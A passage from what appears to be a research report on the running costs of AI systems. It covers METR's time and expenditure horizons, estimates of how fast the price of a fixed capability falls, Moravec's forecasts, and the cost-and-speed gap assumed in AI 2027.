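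| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost nearer the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | – |
| OpenAI's o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| xAI's Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve finally flattens |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |

At $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time. GPT-5's cost per task rises from about $10 to $240 as task length increases less than threefold.

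The models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as capabilities improved. If so, the trend in time horizons partly reflects unsustainable growth in spending, and extending it gives the date when a capability first becomes available, at a price too high for practical use. Ord expected practical use to lag further and further behind the trend.

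Ord was less sure of the prices, and the finding that some models cost more than people depends on them. METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older one, o1, and he suspected that the true costs might be several times lower. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would cost about $117 an hour at its full horizon, slightly less than the engineer.

The rise in cost along each curve is more reliable, because a wrong price per token would shift a model's whole curve without changing its shape. Grok 4's hourly cost increases more than thirtyfold between its best point and its plateau, though at the plateau it is still only about a ninth of the engineer's. The comparison between models is weaker, because Ord had only a few models and OpenAI's expensive reasoning models strongly affect the pattern. He also didn't plot costs against release dates, which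 would show directly whether they rise over time. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, showed a similar relationship but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

### Why successful runs can still be cheap

METR itself reported in 2025 that when an agent completed a task, the run usually cost far less than paying a person to do the same work. This seems to contradict Ord's finding.

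This figure leaves out failed runs, but they would have to be very expensive to reverse the result. If a successful run costs 5% of the human wage, half of all runs fail, and each failure costs four times as much as a success, the total is 25% of the wage per finished task. A failure would have to cost 19 times as much as a success for the total to reach the full wage. Checking the work adds to the total, and could easily be the largest cost for work without automatic tests.

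Both findings can be true because Ord calculates hourly cost from the spending limit per task, not from the average amount spent. The chart he used shows the horizon a model reaches under a given limit. Suppose a model does most two-hour tasks for $5 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $200 each. Raising the limit from $5 to $200 lets it complete those eight-hour tasks, which might raise its horizon from 1.5 hours to 2. Ord's method would then divide $200 by two hours and get $100 an hour, although the typical two-hour task still costs $2.50 an hour.

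His method therefore measures the cost of the last improvement in the time horizon, while METR's finding describes the cost of a typical success. METR's finding is more relevant to an employer deciding whether to use an agent on ordinary tasks within its abilities. The employer can set a low spending limit, accept the cheap successes and give the remaining tasks to people. The cost of the last improvement is more relevant to when a capability appears, because a forecaster who extends the record time horizon may be counting some successes that nobody would pay for.

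The typical success may also be unrepresentative, because agents probably succeed most often on tasks that are easy for them, and those need less computation. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software tasks that take people minutes or hours, so it can't show what the first system able to complete a year-long project would cost to run.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as a person with the same amount of money. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

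METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their improvements. The six took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind every improvement, and raised its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% gain. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

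METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. Each model worked alone for up to five days. The budget covered the cost of running the model and the chips for its experiments. METR repeatedly re-tested every solution that seemed faster, because random variation in training times can look like progress.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, achieved nothing, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. By METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human work would make training 4% faster.

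The contest's maintainer would accept changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and considered some of the others too brittle. Counting only the acceptable changes, Opus 4.8 produced a gain of about 0.9%, which would cost about $2,250 in human labour.

The agents might have done better with a more efficient set-up. They had constant access to 32 chips, and their experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR ignored the contributors' computing costs because they were modest, at $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the agents' horizons much, since their progress flattened out. Even if Opus 4.8 had reached the same 1.5% gain for free, its horizon would have been only $3,750, which is what that gain costs with people. It mainly lacked better ideas, and running it again wouldn't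 help much if it found the same improvements.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The central estimate may well be too low. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR didn't include in the cost of his improvements. Including those hours would raise the human cost and make the agents cheaper by comparison.

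This experiment can show at what budget an agent stops being better value than a person on one well-measured problem, but it provides little evidence about AI research as a whole. In an earlier note on the same contest, METR (2026) warns that training a model this small probably differs a lot from training the largest ones. The agents also worked alone, so the results don't show what a researcher could achieve with an agent's help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test the newer models Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

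An expenditure horizon exists only while agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. If an agent were better value than a person at every budget, there would be no crossing point to measure, and AI would have passed cost parity for that kind of work.

### Low prices at launch

A developer may charge little for a new system even if it is expensive to run. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that AI companies are attracting users with low prices that may not last, and that the need to show profits before going public could push prices up. Ord and METR both relied on the prices companies charge, so their figures would understate the running cost of any model sold at a loss and overstate it for one sold at a large profit.

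Developers can also make a system cheaper to run before they release it, for example by limiting how long it thinks or by training a smaller model to imitate it. Customers might then never see the expensive version. The capability would have been available earlier inside the company at a higher running cost, but that cost would not appear in public prices.

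## How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall?

Since 2023, the price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach it. Published estimates range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900 a year, mostly because researchers measure different things. Nearly all these estimates come from tests made up of short questions, so they are a weaker guide to the price of long projects.

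### What the estimates measure

Most researchers choose a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it over time. Once a cheaper model matches GPT-4's score, for example, they use that model's price instead of GPT-4's.

The price of a completed task depends on the price per token, how many tokens each attempt uses and how often attempts succeed. If the price per token falls to a fifth but a new model writes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Newer models can also use fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

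Tokens also differ in price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) studied programming agents and found that at least 90% of their tokens were cached input, which is text the model has already processed and which is billed at a discount when it is read again. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the bill, because each output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one.

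The price also differs from what the provider spends. Suppose a company spends $2 on computing for a million tokens and charges $10. A year later it spends $1, and competitors have forced its price down to $1.25. The price has fallen eightfold, but the running cost has only halved.

### Epoch AI's price trends

In early 2025, Epoch AI measured price trends on six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, maths, programming and conversation. For each score, it listed every model that reached that score at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices, which gives a constant rate of decline. Prices are per million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

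Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls ranged from factors of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200.

One of these trends, at about 40 times a year, is for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. These are the models behind it:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
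|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell unevenly. It dropped by a factor of 115 between November 2023 and May 2024, then by only a cent in the next seven months. The score is also very low, since guessing would get 25% of the questions right.

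The 900-fold rate needs even more caution. It is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test, and it is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the annual rate assumes that the decline would have continued at the same pace. The slowest trend, for GPT-3.5's score on a programming test, covers 18 months.

Epoch AI fitted a trend only where it had at least four successively cheaper models. This leaves out scores that few cheaper models reached, so the median rate of decline may be too high for capabilities in general.

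The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, because they use so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. For the rest, Epoch AI checked whether the cost of running the whole test had fallen as fast as the price per token. The two rates were similar in most of the six cases. Where they differed most, the cost of the test fell by a factor of 200 a year and the price per token by a factor of 400.

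### The cost of a whole test

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest prices then available, which let them include reasoning models. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with equal scores.

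| Test | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The programming estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost. Gundlach and colleagues put the overall decline at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They think their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's because they count tokens, start later and have many more models for each test.

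Epoch AI has since moved to measuring the cost of whole answers as well. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of achieving a fixed score has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, the estimate uses five tests of maths, science, chess and other puzzles. The cost fell 39% to 43% a quarter on the games (a factor of roughly 7 to 9 a year) and 50% to 52% a quarter on the maths (roughly 16 to 19 a year).

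In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly in 2025, at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Emberson and Roodman warn that the exact figures are uncertain, because there are only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them, but they consider it indisputable that the price fell very fast.

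### Why the best models cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise while the cost of a given score falls, because higher scores can take much more inference. In their illustration, the price of inference falls to a tenth, and so does the cost of matching the old record. But a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did.

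The exact rate of increase is uncertain because the data cover only five to seven record-setting models for each test. But higher spending clearly explains some of the progress. At a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. The effect was much smaller for maths and programming, perhaps because developers improved those skills through extra training, which does not directly raise running costs.

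ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, shows how high the first price of a capability can be. An early version of o3 did very well on it in December 2024. In a mode that used relatively little computation, o3 cost $27 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the capability was available but had not reached cost parity. A score of 88% took far more computation and cost roughly $4,500 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, which uses that figure to show how much more efficient GPT-5.2 was a year later. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of this high-computation mode closer to $3,000 per puzzle.

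Public rankings can leave out the first system to reach a capability if it was expensive to run. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If a more expensive system succeeded first, a price history based on the leaderboard would start too late and at too low a price, making the decline look smaller than it was. Some of the leaderboard's costs are also estimates based on another model's prices.

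### What other buyers pay

These rates apply to someone who switches to a cheaper model as soon as one appears. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real customers don't do this and so save less.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Louis Zhu, 2026) presents a price index that covers the whole range of models on sale. It combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability for each model, then estimates how the price per token changed from month to month at constant capability.

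From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a fixed level of capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Models that stayed on sale became only 7% cheaper a year, and the average listed price rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because new models were better than old ones at similar prices.

Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, although the interval for that period is wide enough to include a substantial fall.

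A 40% fall is much smaller than a 13-fold fall. Averaging over all models explains only part of the difference, because the lowest prices Zhu tracked also fell much less than 13-fold. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 37% a year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell 57%. Another likely reason is that Zhu measures the price per token, while Emberson and Roodman measure the price per answer, which also falls when a new model needs fewer tokens.

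*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds similarly slow declines, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. The first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. A revised version withdraws that result. The direction of the trend depends on the period and on how many months each calculation covers:

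| Method | Period | Change per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Rolling windows of 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Rolling windows of 13 months | March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Every interval includes both a rise and a fall. The main problem is that Zhu's source measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to use that number for all earlier months. If a developer had reduced a model's token use before that measurement, the index would not show it.

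Zhu maintains that prices per token fell faster at constant capability than the prices of individual models did. The size of that fall is much less certain: the central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu handles errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks link old models to new ones. So there is no good evidence that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, but Zhu's data also cannot confirm the rapid fall that Epoch AI reports.

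### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of falling prices by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The price of these models should therefore fall only as technology improves. If prices across all models fall faster than that, it suggests that companies are also accepting lower profit margins.

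For hardware they use an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, or by a factor of 1.4. Dividing their other results by this factor, and then by each other, gives this breakdown:

| Cause | Science test | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Competition and other market effects | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
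| Total fall per year | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Multiplying the factors, 1.4 × 3.2 × 1.2, gives about 5.3. Algorithms are the largest cause on both tests. The estimate for competition is the least certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap widely. Epoch AI looked for evidence that shrinking margins had lowered prices and found nothing clear.

"Algorithms" here covers every technical improvement except hardware, including smaller models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored much higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge and cost 8 cents per million tokens. Developers improve small models by training them on more text, or by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

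The website AI Frontier reports that the model size needed for one level of capability fell 142-fold in two years, or about 12-fold a year. This is far more than the whole effect of algorithms in the table, probably because the figure is based on the smallest model that reaches a single, fairly easy level. The fall in size is not an extra factor to multiply by the others.

Providers have also learned to run the same model more efficiently. Quantization stores the model's parameters with fewer digits, so they take up less memory, and batching lets a chip serve many users at once. AI Frontier estimates that such methods now let a chip answer 5 to 10 times as many requests as three years ago, which would be a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 a year. These savings also overlap with the figures in the table.

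Competition may have become stronger since Gundlach and colleagues collected their data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks in summer 2026. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite*, a French news report, links the falling prices partly to freely available Chinese models. It cites a Silicon Data index that stood at 97 cents per million tokens on 1 September 2026. Neither report shows how much of the recent fall in prices came from lower margins and how much from lower costs.

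### What could slow the decline

Competition can remove a profit margin only once. In the earlier example, the company's price fell eightfold in a year, from $10 to $1.25, while its computing cost halved to $1. If the cost halves again the next year, to 50 cents, the price can fall by at most a factor of 2.5 before the company starts losing money.

Quantization also has limits. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts memory use by three quarters but leaves few bits to remove. In 2024, the investment firm a16z already doubted that the cost savings from quantization would keep growing, and thought the decline in prices might slow.

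Hardware has improved more predictably than algorithms, but hardware alone would only halve the price about every two years. The future rate of decline therefore depends mostly on algorithms. If algorithms cut the price by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3.2, and margins stayed the same, the total yearly reduction would drop from a factor of about 4.6 to about 2.1.

The decline seems to slow as a capability gets older. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that, in Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of achieving a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. That is about a 75-fold fall per year at first and a 5-fold fall per year later. If the initial rate continued for two years, the cost would fall 5,600-fold. If the rate instead slowed evenly over that time, the cost would fall about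 350-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference between levels of ability. The cost of scoring in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, although they did not test this. Another possible reason is that developers often set records with extra computation, and the next version can leave out what proved unnecessary. In both cases, much of the early fall is a one-time correction.

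### From short tests to long tasks

Cheap models may score well partly because they were trained with the tests in mind. A small model whose training data includes the test questions, or close copies of them, can match a large model on the test and still be much worse at real work. The measured price of the capability then falls faster than the price of useful work.

Zhu checked ten benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones. Six of the nine he could test showed patterns consistent with such contamination, although differences between generations of models could also explain them. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%, using the best estimate of each model's capability.

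Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. Suppose a large model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a cheap one 98%. They score almost the same on a test of single steps, but in a 100-step job where any mistake means failure, the large model succeeds 37% of the time and the cheap one 13%. The cheap model would have to cost about a third as much per attempt to match the large one's cost per success, even if checking the results were free. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes would narrow the difference.

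SWE-bench Verified is the closest of these tests to real work, since the model has to change actual software, but its trend is the least certain. No comparable price history exists for longer projects. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the inference cost of a process run by agents will rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models, because agents make many requests for a single task. That forecast is about how much computation companies will use for a process, so the price of any fixed piece of work could still fall.

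There is also a reason to expect the cost of long tasks to fall quickly, at least at first. On short tests, the newest and hardest capabilities became cheaper fastest, and the first agents to finish a year-long project will probably be inefficient too.

Better chips and more efficient serving make the same model cheaper to run on any task, so those savings should carry over to long tasks almost in full. The savings from switching to a smaller model carry over only if the smaller model can finish the job. Its ability to do so has been easiest to show on short tests, which are also where the largest measured cost declines come from.

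## How long might the wait be between first and cheap?

If the running cost of a capability falls by the same factor every year, the wait until it reaches a lower target follows from a short formula:

wait in years = ln(starting cost / target cost) / ln(yearly factor of decline)

Suppose the first system able to do some job costs $3,000 an hour, and the people who do that job earn $100 an hour. The cost has to fall 30-fold to match their pay. If it falls tenfold each year, that takes ln 30 / ln 10, or about 1.5 years.

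| Fall in cost per year | Wait for a 30-fold reduction | Wait for a 1,000-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 50 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 200 times | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

Recent estimates of how fast prices fall for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model range from about 5-fold to 13-fold a year. The rates of 50 and 200 are medians that Epoch AI published in early 2025. If chips were the only thing improving, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, the 30-fold reduction would take ten years and the 1,000-fold reduction twenty.

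If costs fall tenfold a year, a forecaster who sets the starting cost ten times too low underestimates the wait by only one year. An error in the rate of decline matters more because it multiplies the whole wait, which doubles if costs fall by a factor of 3.2 a year instead of 10.

The rate of decline may also change over time. In Emberson and Roodman's data, the cost of achieving a new test score falls about 75-fold a year at first and 5-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows evenly between those rates and then holds steady, the first 30-fold reduction takes about 11 months and a 1,000-fold reduction takes 2.6 years. Extending the average pace of the first 11 months would put the 1,000-fold reduction at 1.9 years.

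### Moravec's two dates

In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was already giving one date for a machine that could match a human brain and a later date for a cheaper version. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he calculated that matching the brain would take 10,000 supercomputers at $10 million each, or $100 billion in total. Because the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s, he expected one $10 million computer to be enough in another 20 years. He thought special-purpose circuits could cut the price to a year's salary in the same time.

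His best-known dates come from his book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec estimated there that a humanlike computer needs to perform 10 trillion operations per second. If progress continued, he expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. (Looking back in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he remembered the cheaper machine as costing $10,000, but the price in the book is $1,000.)

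A drop from $10 million to $1,000 over 20 years is a 10,000-fold reduction, or a factor of about 1.6 a year. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec gave a slightly slower rate, a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate the wait would be about 27 years.

Both dates did well as hardware forecasts. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) cites the 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, as the cheap machine. It performs about 80 trillion operations per second at low precision and cost $2,000 to $4,000 at the time of the review. Adjusted for inflation since 1988, that price may already be below Moravec's $1,000.

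But the Virginia Tech machine did not run a human-level AI, because nobody knew how to write one. Moravec's 20 years are the wait between expensive and cheap hardware. The wait between expensive and cheap AI would be the same only if the software had been ready when the expensive hardware was. If the software arrives after the hardware has become cheap, the first human-level AI will be cheap to run.

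Moravec came to doubt that anyone would pay for the expensive version. In 1974 he thought a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he was hoping for an effort like that put into weapons laboratories, and by the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer for AI was unlikely. In a discussion on an Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies site, he recalled that most supercomputers went to code-breakers or laboratories designing nuclear weapons, and that even the national weather service had to use cheaper machines.

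Moravec (1998) argued in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when real people cost so little, so AI research had to wait for cheaper computing power. This would make the wait between the first system and a cheap one short, because the first would not appear until it was nearly affordable.

The argument fits the computing budgets of the 1990s better than those of today's AI companies, which gain customers and investors by showing what their systems can do. OpenAI spent thousands of dollars per puzzle running o3 on a test whose puzzles people were paid about $5 each to solve. A company willing to do that can make a capability available long before using it makes economic sense.

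### How cheap is cheap enough?

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, questioned Moravec's $1,000 target and expected someone to build the machine by the time it cost $1 million. A computer that ran day and night for three years, replacing a worker paid $50 an hour, would be worth about that much. A $1,000 computer that worked only 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than it could earn.

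By her estimate, the cost of computing fell tenfold about every four years. Raising the acceptable price from $1,000 to $1 million therefore makes the date about 12 years earlier, with no change in the technology. The choice of price matters less at today's faster rates, but if costs fall tenfold a year, a thousandfold difference still moves the date by three years.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, which is undated, forecasts a similar pace. It supposes that a human-level AI costs $1 million in 2020, and concludes that the price would be $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040, "give or take a decade". A thousandfold drop every ten years means the cost halves about once a year.

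Newman's calculation in Second Thoughts in 2023 gave a shorter wait because he included better algorithms as well as better chips. The computation that a dollar buys was growing about 27% a year, and AI algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these would cut the price of running an AI by a factor of 3.2 a year, or about ten every two years. An AI that starts at $1,000 an hour would therefore reach $1 an hour in six years, compared with 29 years if only the chips improved.

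The AI would become competitive in many jobs well before the six years were over, because it would cost $100 an hour after two years and $10 after four. It would undercut specialists long before it undercut the worst-paid workers. If the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, it would drop from $1,000 to $1 in 2.7 to 4.3 years. Newman warned that the wait could also be longer than six years, because the first AGI might cost more than $1,000 an hour and neither trend was certain to continue.

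### The cost-and-speed gap in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a wait of this kind directly in the gaps method behind *AI 2027*. The wait starts when a system can do the work of an AI company's engineers at the same cost and speed as people. It ends with the superhuman coder, when the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast as an engineer.

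Their gap begins at cost parity, so it leaves out any earlier period when the system can do the work but costs more than an engineer. They estimate how long a system takes to go from affordable to extremely cheap and fast.

Lifland's median estimate of the wait was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic's median was 6 months (1 to 36), and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 13.5 months (4.5 to 36). These figures assume AI progress at its 2024 pace.

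Lifland started from Epoch AI's price trends, which showed prices falling by a median factor of 50 a year. He expected costs to fall faster for agents, since newer agents also need fewer tokens for the same task. He also thought costs would fall faster when they started high. No amount of spending on GPT-2, a model from 2019, could buy the performance of a 2025 agent, so the cost of a capability is in effect infinite before it starts to fall.

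His other evidence came from RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks. Between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of a given score had fallen about tenfold in four months, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. He gave this less weight because the improvement between those versions seemed unusually large. Overall, he thought a 30-fold reduction in cost would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years.

Lifland then widened the range to 0.2 to 3 years because cheaper models are not always much faster, and widened it again to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure". The second change also cut the median wait from 9.3 months to 7.6, apparently unintentionally. The median of a log-normal is the geometric mean of the interval's ends, and he had halved the bottom end but raised the top by only a third. Rounding 0.1 years to one month reduced the median further, to 6.9 months.

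Jurkovic mostly agreed with Lifland but compared particular models. GPT-4o mini, released roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, performed about as well at a small fraction of the price, and DeepSeek R1 roughly matched the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for much less. He took both comparisons to mean that the price of a given level of performance fell about tenfold per year. His best guess was that the first systems with the necessary skills would be prohibitively expensive and would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to cost less than an engineer.

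If costs fall tenfold a year, that alone would take one to two years, much longer than his median of six months. His median makes sense only if costs fall faster than in his examples or if there is a good chance the first systems are already cheap. He considered the second possibility, reasoning that developers might never let running costs rise far above the cost of human workers.

The FutureSearch forecasters estimated the wait under several assumptions. If lower cost also brings higher speed, a 30-fold cost reduction is enough, which takes about 10.5 months if cost falls 50-fold a year. If cost and speed each need a separate 30-fold improvement, the combined improvement needed is 900-fold, which takes about three years at tenfold a year. They thought this case too conservative. If the system starts out five times as fast as a person, the combined improvement needed is only 180-fold, which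 takes a little over two years at the same rate.

In December 2025 the forecasters added a note admitting a mistake in Lifland's reasoning about cost and speed. Suppose an agent becomes 30 times faster at the same cost per second. Each task then costs a thirtieth as much, and Lifland had counted the two gains together as closing the gap. But the company can still afford to run only as many agents at once as before, and the milestone requires 30 times as many.

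The corrected calculation puts copies and speed on one scale. It assumes that making agents twice as fast is worth having four times as many, because extra agents can't help with steps that must happen in sequence. The milestone then requires a gain of 30 × 30², or 27,000. On the RE-Bench trend, agents became ten times as fast in four months, which is a 100-fold gain on this scale, so the gap is about 0.7 years. In the example from Epoch AI's trends, a company could run 15 times as many agents at twice the speed after nine months. That is a 60-fold gain, so the gap is 1.9 years.

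Those figures are about 9 and 22 months, both longer than Lifland's original median. The mistake therefore made the wait look too short, although the corrected figures are well inside his 80% interval.

The method based on time horizons had a shorter allowance of 4 months, with an interval from 0.5 to 30 months. Lifland and Jurkovic got it by cutting the 6.9-month estimate roughly in half, because the agents in METR's tests were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average and about five times as fast. The 4-month allowance therefore has the same mistake as the 6.9-month estimate.

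### What the intervals imply

The table shows the log-normal curve that fits each forecaster's 80% interval. (For FutureSearch this gives a median of 12.7 months, slightly below the 13.5 they reported.)

| Forecaster | 80% interval | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 1 to 48 months | 0.7 months | 6.9 months | 21.7 months | 36% |
| Jurkovic | 1 to 36 months | 0.8 months | 6 months | 15.9 months | 31% |
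| FutureSearch | 4.5 to 36 months | 6.6 months | 12.7 months | 17.7 months | 53% |

The most likely wait in Lifland's forecast is about three weeks, but the forecast has only a 7% chance of a wait that short. It has a 20% chance of a wait longer than two years.

Whether Lifland or FutureSearch forecasts the longer wait also depends on whether a reader compares medians or means. Lifland's median is about half of FutureSearch's, but his mean is four months longer because his interval extends to four years. The median might matter to an investor choosing between cheap AI soon and cheap AI later, but calculating the expected cost of paying high prices in the meantime requires the mean.

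### Adding the wait to the first date

Forecasting when a capability will be cheap requires adding an uncertain wait to the uncertain date when it first becomes available. The mean date for cheap availability is always the mean first date plus the mean wait, whether or not the two are related, but medians and modes usually can't be added this way.

The table starts with a time until the first advanced AI that has a median of 5 years and a σ of 1, then adds a wait with Lifland's distribution. It assumes that the two are independent.

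| Value | Years to first availability | Wait in years | Simple sum | Actual value for the cheap date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.8 | 0.06 | 1.9 | About 3 |
| Median | 5.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | About 6.6 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10 | 10 |

Adding the medians gives a date a year too early, because one long delay is enough to make the total long. The same is true of the gaps in the *AI 2027* model.

Subtracting one published median from the other does not give the median wait either. In this example the medians are 5 years and 6.6 years, a difference of 1.6 years, but the median wait is seven months. Comparing the headline dates of two forecasts is therefore a poor way to estimate the cost gap, even when the same person made both.

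The date a capability first arrives and the wait until it becomes cheap are probably positively correlated. If algorithms improve more slowly than expected, the capability arrives later and then takes longer to become cheap. This correlation makes the date when it becomes cheap more uncertain. In the example, the 80% interval for that date runs from about 2.1 to 21 years if the arrival date and the wait are independent, and from 1.5 to 22 if they always move together. In the second case, the median is 5.6 years, exactly the sum of the median time to arrival and the median wait.

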